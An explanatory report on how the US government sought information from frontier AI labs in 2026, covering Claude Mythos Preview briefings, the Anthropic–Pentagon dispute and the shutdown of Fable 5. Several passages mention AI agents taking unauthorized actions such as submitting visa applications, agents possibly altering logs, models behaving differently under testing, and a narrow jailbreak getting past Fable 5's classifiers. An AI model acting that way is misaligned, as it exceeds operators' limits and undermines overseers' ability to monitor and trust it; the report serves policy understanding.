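# Government pressure on AI labs to share information with national security officials during a capability emergency

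## What is a capability emergency, and what do officials want to know?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies, usually called labs, test and use a model internally before they release it, so they tend to be the first to know when it has gained a dangerous skill or done something nobody asked it to do. National security officials want this information early enough to act on it. During 2026 the US government sought it through testing agreements, an executive order and, from October, a White House task force that is considering mandatory incident reports. Much of the argument between labs and the government is about how much a lab should share, how soon, and with which part of the government.

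A capability emergency is a situation in which a new AI ability, a failed safeguard or an AI agent's unauthorized action may threaten national security before officials understand it. No statute uses the term, and applying it to a case has no legal effect. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar concept, which it calls time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI. It divides the government's task into detection (officials receive the information), escalation (somebody recognizes the threat and passes the information to senior officials) and response (those officials intervene in time). The labs matter most at the detection stage.

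There is no agreed line between an emergency and an ordinary problem. For the narrower case of loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. A lab's own staff are therefore often the first to decide how serious an event is, and if they judge it to be minor, they may see no reason to tell anyone. Delay can be harmful. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

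### Three triggers

A model may gain a dangerous ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was the subject of government briefings in 2026 because of its advanced hacking skills.

The safeguards a lab uses to stop its model from helping with dangerous requests may fail. In a hypothetical case from Wasil and colleagues, someone finds a cheap way to bypass a model's safeguards within a few months of its release, and the model then makes biological weapons easier to develop.

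Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser, may also act without authorization. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026.

These are worth keeping apart because the government's terms cover some better than others. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, created the category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) assigns models to this category based on their advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

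For agents, the newer term is "SI control incident". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the name President Trump has told the executive branch to use for AI.) *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out, a computer system is the target of an "incident" in federal cybersecurity law, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both kinds of incident.

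The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, and the agencies treat an action as instructed even when an attacker steers the agent with instructions hidden in text that it reads. A jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards, would seem to fall outside the definition for the same reason. Neither document therefore has a separate official term for failed safeguards. However, the new task force is to review how agencies learn of jailbreaks, breaches and hacks, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

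### What a lab holds

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says policymakers need to understand how companies intend their models to behave, how well the models meet those goals, what the models can do, and how the companies are preparing for national security risks. The labs hold the evidence for all of this, in roughly six forms.

| What the lab holds | What decision it informs | Why the lab guards it |
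|---|---|---|
| Test results, including results for versions without safeguards | Whether to warn the operators of power grids, banks and other critical systems, and how urgently | Rivals could see how far the lab has come; attackers could see what to try |
| The model itself, including its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Whether the lab's own findings hold up, and whether defenders could use the model | Whoever copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it |
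| Logs of the model's actions | Which outside systems need repair, and whether an agent is still active | Logs can expose working methods and customers' data, and may become evidence in a lawsuit |
| Training plans | How long agencies have to prepare for the next rise in ability | Plans disclose the lab's methods, timing and spending to competitors |
| Security breaches | Whether to treat a model as being in foreign hands, and which other labs to alert | Disclosure harms the lab's reputation and may point to a weakness it has not yet fixed |
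| Researchers' judgement of what comes next | Which threats to plan for, and where to send scarce testers | Opinions draw on unpublished research and may contradict the company's public position |

CSET emphasizes the two motives that recur in the right-hand column. Companies may resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons, and may hesitate to report harm because of their reputation. Legal exposure is a further motive, since a log that officials urgently need as evidence can also be a liability for the lab. National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape what opponents can demand in litigation, and advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege.

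News of a breach loses value fastest. Wasil and colleagues stress that once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and the government has fewer options. News of training plans loses value most slowly, and an official who hears it a week late has probably lost little.

CSET notes that the government may prefer not to disclose a new capability while it works out a response. So an agency may ask a lab that shares a finding to keep it from the public, even if the lab would rather publish it. CSET also sees strong reasons for disclosure, including the risk that too much secrecy would create mistrust abroad.

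### Five forms of request

A briefing is the easiest to arrange. Company staff tell officials what they have found and what they intend to do, and officials can ask questions on the spot. MeriTalk reported in October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and industry. But a briefing gives officials only the lab's account. They cannot tell from it whether the tests were any good, whether the speaker left something out, or whether the lab has misread its own model. To check a briefing, they need at least one of the other four.

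Access to the model lets the government run its own tests. The main tester is a Commerce Department centre inside NIST, known as CAISI until autumn 2026 and as CAISSI since. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models not yet released, and said that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about whether it could have fulfilled it. Government testers can also use material that a lab does not have, such as the classified datasets on chemical and biological risks that CSET describes.

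A test covers only what the testers thought to try, and Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently in testing than in use. So a poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Access to a model also doesn't show officials what agents built on it have already done.

For that, officials need documents and logs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a finding from the May workshop that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators cannot count on making an agent repeat itself. The agencies' October guide therefore asks labs to preserve a wide range of material, including, according to National Law Review, model weights, checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), network logs, and records of actions that an agent attempted and the system rejected. Investigators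 can use time-stamped records of this kind to reconstruct the sequence of events.

Records are less reliable for explaining why an agent acted as it did, and they omit anything nobody logged. They are also of little use if the agent could alter them, which is presumably why the guide tells labs to keep agents away from the monitoring systems. Written plans and risk assessments record what the lab meant to do, so officials still have to find out whether the lab did it.

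Notice of an incident is narrower than any of these. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes a formal notification to a designated government body from "information sharing", the continuing exchange among labs, researchers and governments. A notice shows that the lab believes something has happened and when it told the government. An early notice can't establish much about cause or extent, because the lab often won't know these yet, but waiting until it does loses most of the benefit of giving notice.

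Whether the government learns of a worrying capability also depends on what developers must report. The 2023 executive order in force when Wasil and colleagues wrote required developers of certain powerful models to report the results of safety tests. If a researcher had noticed a worrying capability during development, outside any formal test, the developer would not have had to tell the government.

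That researcher might well mention it in conversation. Wasil and colleagues argue that people working on the newest systems are often among the first to notice unexpected abilities and early signs of risk. They suggest asking these people which capabilities worry them most and how much AI is speeding up the lab's own research. In their hypothetical biological case, some of the lab's scientists doubt that the safeguards will hold, others think they will, and the executives side with the optimists. A briefing from those executives would sound confident even if they were honest, but an official who spoke to the doubters would learn of the dispute.

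Officials who talk to a researcher get an opinion, however well informed. The researcher may see only a small part of a large project, and researchers who are worried may be wrong. Confidentiality agreements may also stop employees from speaking freely.

Officials need different items from this list of five depending on what triggered the emergency. If a model has a new ability, a briefing followed by access to the model gives them much of what they need. If an agent has entered someone else's system, they most urgently need notice and logs, and access to the model is of limited use. If a safeguard has failed, they need the jailbreak method itself and the model in the form the public uses. A copy with its safeguards removed is useful for measuring raw ability, but it would be the wrong version to test in this case.

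### Who asks

Several parts of the US government have an interest in the answers, and the interests differ:

- The White House wants a picture complete enough to set policy and to decide which agency acts.
- The NSA wants to know whether a model could be a dangerous hacking tool, and its director decides which models are covered frontier models.
- CISA wants to know what civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure must defend against, and it receives reports of cybersecurity incidents.
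- CAISSI wants the models themselves, for testing, and the Commerce Department has designated it industry's primary point of contact for that work.
- The Treasury wants to know which software flaws AI has found, because the June order put it in charge of forming a clearinghouse to coordinate their repair.
- The director of national intelligence wants incident reports that are prompt and complete, and has led the Super Intelligence Force since Trump announced it on 4 October 2026.

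The White House task force mentioned above is called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

A lab with bad news can therefore report to several offices. The October guide sends voluntary reports of control incidents to CAISSI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, while cybersecurity reports that the law already requires go to CISA and law enforcement. This arrangement may still change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Wasil and colleagues had worried that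 a junior official who received an alarming report would not know whom to tell, and with this many offices involved, a lab could have the same problem.

### Why the government depends on the labs

Under the June order, developers cannot opt out of the NSA's classified assessments of their models and may never learn the results, according to Breaking Defense (2026). But the order leaves early access voluntary, so the NSA cannot benchmark a model that a lab has neither released nor offered.

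The government is also short of technical expertise. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found technical expertise in advanced AI "concentrated in a handful of companies", with the government "playing catch-up". CSET adds that the government was directly involved in funding and developing earlier technologies, which gave it insight into them that it lacks with frontier AI.

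In November 2026, CISA official Rob Karas said that his team had asked an AI system to take apart a web application, and that it had gained the ability to run commands on the target computer remotely. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that three testers with 60 years of combined experience could not work out how the system had done so. This is one anecdote, and it concerns a system that the team could use freely. Officials would presumably find it harder to understand a model they have only heard described.

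CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations suggest that the government has had some ability to assess AI models, at least when labs cooperate. CNAS doubted that labs would keep cooperating voluntarily, because it expected transparency to become more burdensome for them. It also thought that companies lack the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks in the national interest.

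Labs also depend on agencies, which hold intelligence about foreign hackers and classified knowledge of weapons. Without that information, a lab may not grasp how serious its own test result is. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and CSET cites the arrangement as a working partnership.

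## How did officials learn what Claude Mythos Preview could do?

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. US officials learned what it could do mainly from Anthropic, through briefings, calls and meetings that spring. At the time, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which was trying to remove the company's products, while some other agencies were asking for the model.

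### Before the release

Anthropic says it approached the government first. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities, offensive and defensive, before any external release. The company told Platformer, for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that CISA and CAISI were among those briefed. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an unnamed source close to the matter giving much the same account. That source may well have been speaking for Anthropic, so this is weak corroboration.

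It is unclear how early the briefings began. About two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic accidentally leaked a blog post describing the model, so officials could have read about it in the press. Some companies also had the model by then. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, mentions partners who had already been using it for several weeks. The spokesperson's phrase "external release" could mean the first time any outsider had access, in which case senior officials heard of the model before these companies used it. It could also mean the April announcement, in which case some of the companies may have been using the model before senior officials heard of it.

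Anthropic decided what to share in these briefings. It also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer wrote on the day of the release that it was unclear whether officials were accepting the offer. Officials could question the company's staff but may have had no other way to check what they heard.

About a week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of leading technology companies to ask about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Varghese in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*. The participants included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and the heads of the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. heise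 online also lists Elon Musk of xAI. The details come from a CNBC report that relied on two anonymous sources, and Anthropic declined to comment on the call.

Vance had championed AI deregulation. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, citing other media, reports that he became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

On a call of this kind, unlike in a briefing by a single lab, officials can ask the lab's rivals whether its claims are plausible and how soon their own models will catch up. But executives presumably say little about unreleased models while their competitors are listening, and officials still had only what the companies told them.

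### The release and the bank meeting

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it was giving the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers obtained similar models.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Officials also had reason to worry about other models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that in about six months, freely downloadable models might match the best ones at finding bugs, and every ransomware gang could then use those models.

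Officials and the public could check some of what Anthropic announced. The company published technical details of some flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that outsiders can later confirm that it had the details in April. This is good evidence that the flaws were real, but much weaker evidence of how often the model fails or how it would perform against a well-defended network. US officials could also read a second opinion from UK AISI, which had tested the model itself and called it a "step up" over its predecessors (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

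On the day of the release, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. The officials wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

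Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on television three days later, so the evidence for it does not come only from anonymous sources. He said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic gave a different reason in its announcement. It wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely. Both accounts may be true, but they imply different things about who would decide when to release the model. Neither mentions a written agreement.

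The banks may also have given officials a way to test Anthropic's claims. heise online, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that several banks had access to Mythos and that the government had asked them to use it to search for vulnerabilities. If the banks shared their results with the government, officials would have had evidence from organizations with no stake in making the model look impressive.

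### The dispute with the Pentagon

At the time, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that this status lets the government limit a company's defense contracts or exclude it from them because it might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two bans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every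 federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company under two laws.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to veto military decisions. Officials also found the two banned categories too vague and feared that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It regards the designation as punishment for arguing this in public.

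In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked enforcement of Trump's order to the agencies. On 8 April, the day after the Mythos announcement, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation under the second law while it considered the case. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic was therefore barred from Pentagon contracts during the weeks of Mythos meetings, but could still do business with the rest of the government.

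The two courts have since reached opposite results, partly because the laws differ. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which deals with the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

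On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to allow the two military uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency and to Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge would have required malicious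 intent.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction against the first designation stands. The second designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defense contractors to treat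 it as binding.

The ruling could also make labs less candid. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical commentary, notes that the majority gave weight to concerns Anthropic had expressed about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. A lab's lawyers might conclude that frank remarks to officials about what a model should not do can later count against the company. But the majority found that Hegseth acted because contract negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. On that reasoning, a lab that briefs officials about a dangerous capability faces little risk if it has no contract dispute with them.

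### Other agencies seek the model

Several agencies asked in April whether they could use Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that the White House's Office of Management and Budget replied by email that it was looking into the matter. Civilian departments such as Energy and Treasury, which help protect the electric grid and the financial system, had reason to ask because they could use the model to learn where companies and local governments were vulnerable.

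The administration was divided. One unnamed official told Axios that talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Pentagon. Another said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, but accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government. That suspicion was reasonable on its face, since a lab's warnings about its model's power also advertise the model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar and a frequent critic of Anthropic, shared the general suspicion but said on a podcast that in this case the cyber claims were "more on the real side".

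On 17 April Amodei went to the White House to meet Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The White House seems to have initiated the meeting. It was seeking wider access to the model, and Boak and O'Brien had reported that Wiles planned to sound Amodei out about it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) quotes the White House calling the meeting "productive and constructive" and reports a similarly positive statement from Anthropic. Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources, who say that the participants discussed government use of Mythos and Anthropic's security practices, and that the next steps would involve departments other than the Pentagon. An unnamed official also told Boak and O'Brien that any technology the government might use would need a period of technical evaluation, which nobody expected the meeting itself to provide.

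Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed sources. One of them said that the model was also in wider use within the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. If so, part of the department was relying on a company that it was describing in court as a security risk. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

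It was also unclear what the NSA was using the model for. Other organizations with access mostly scanned their own systems for flaws, and the NSA may have been doing the same. Either way, it would have been able to check Anthropic's claims without relying on a briefing, but the officials who had attended the briefings may not have seen the agency's results.

### The objection to wider access

At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, which would have raised the total from roughly 50 to 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal and to Bloomberg, which cited one anonymous official. Anthropic declined to comment.

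Officials reportedly objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the model down for the government. The fear of misuse was easy to understand, because a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. The doubt about computing power suggests that officials had begun to see the model as something the government itself needed. To assess either objection properly, they needed information that Anthropic held, such as how it vetted new users and how much spare computing capacity it had.

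The published accounts describe a disagreement and mention no formal order, but Anthropic still seems to have waited before expanding access. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 new organizations, more than twice the number that the White House had opposed, after "several weeks of close collaboration" with partners, the security industry and the US government. Each organization had to meet security requirements first. The post does not mention the White House's objection, and it is not publicly known whether officials dropped it or on what terms.

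### Who led the response

Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent was unhappy with the pace of the early response to Mythos. He thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. The two men also disagreed about how to divide responsibilities between them. This account relies on several officials and other people familiar with the matter, all anonymous.

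Unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* said the clash had deepened by June. Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies in the White House believed Cairncross lacked urgency. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, said the two were working closely together.

The national cyber director and Bessent each had a plausible claim to lead. The director's office exists to coordinate cybersecurity policy, while Bessent was responsible for the financial system and companies trusted him. Bessent had also persuaded Wiles to take the risk to banks seriously, which helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

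### What the briefings achieved

The briefings quickly got the attention of senior officials. Vance and Bessent were questioning company heads about a week before the release, bank chiefs heard a warning on release day, and the president's chief of staff met Amodei ten days later. Anthropic was in court against the administration at the time, which suggests that a sufficiently alarming capability can get officials to listen to a lab even if they distrust it. Written test results sent to a technical office might not have gotten their attention, or not as quickly.

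What officials learned depended a great deal on Anthropic's willingness to come forward. Its reasons included its stated concern about cyberattacks and, as a skeptical official suggested, its need for allies. A lab that feared a delay to its product might have kept quiet, and the spring's meetings did not require the next lab to come forward. The meetings also did not establish which office should receive such a warning, what it had to contain, or who could allow more companies to use a dangerous model.

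In early May the White House was still considering an executive order on vetting new models, possibly with a formal government review, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House was separately drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and use the company's new models. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

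The White House postponed the executive order again on 21 May. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and early access remained voluntary.

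## What happened when Washington ordered two Anthropic models offline?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised to share more information with the government.

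### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's later account of the episode, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests for help with tasks such as hacking and stop the model from answering. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work. Anyone who got around Fable 5's classifiers might therefore gain access to some of the hacking capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organizations.

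The government knew about the release. US officials and UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch, but this claim comes from one anonymous source on Anthropic's side.

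Some officials were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

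Then researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic according to GeekWire, found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. This account comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, who told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy was also worried about other labs' models. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* mentions warnings from other technology executives, so Jassy may not have been the only one to call. Amazon says it does not share details of such discussions.

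Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of the next day. An administration official said that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. David Sacks, now an outside adviser to Trump, wrote that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Amodei reportedly told officials that the problem was limited and specific. If so, he must have known roughly what it was, though he may have learned this from Amazon.

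Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### The letter and the law behind it

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

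His authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", so the rules could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

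Companies can usually learn from published rules whether they need a licence, but Commerce can also privately tell one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

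The procedure is fast partly because few people have to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

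The breadth of the letter was new in three ways:

- It covered every foreign person in every country, although the military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
- It seems to have treated the model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights.
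- It treated remote access as an export. Fable 5's users send it requests over the internet and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that using cloud software in this way is not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it the power to regulate remote access.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to vacate the order. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the government on one point, saying that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for the fear that foreign military intelligence would want them.

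The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Reporters obtained copies, and officials confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, but other labs could not tell whether the same reasoning applied to their models. On 18 June four House members wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence and for the names of the agencies and outside evaluators that had prepared it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure that the Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology.

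### What each side knew

Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

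In the same statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and Amazon had told it about the finding directly. But Anthropic had to guess whether this was the government's only concern, and it may have guessed wrong. The legal finding in Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence, while Anthropic's public reply dealt almost entirely with the jailbreak.

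According to media reports cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), worries about unauthorized Chinese access also contributed to the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this motive rests on anonymous sources. If officials did have intelligence about such access, they could have told Anthropic what to look for. Anthropic was keeping customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it could have searched those records.

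The published evidence on the jailbreak's severity favours Anthropic. The company repeated Amazon's tests on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the 12 June statement. Every model Anthropic tried could also write such code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

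These were Anthropic's own tests, and it badly wanted its product back. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The tests can't show whether a skilled attacker could have used the same technique on harder targets. Officials had reason to worry about this, though they have published no evidence that it was possible.

Kessler denied that officials had merely reacted to Amazon. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee. He said the government does its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's view of the safeguards was probably not the reason for the order. The timing also suggests that Amazon's report prompted the decision, even if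 officials had other worries.

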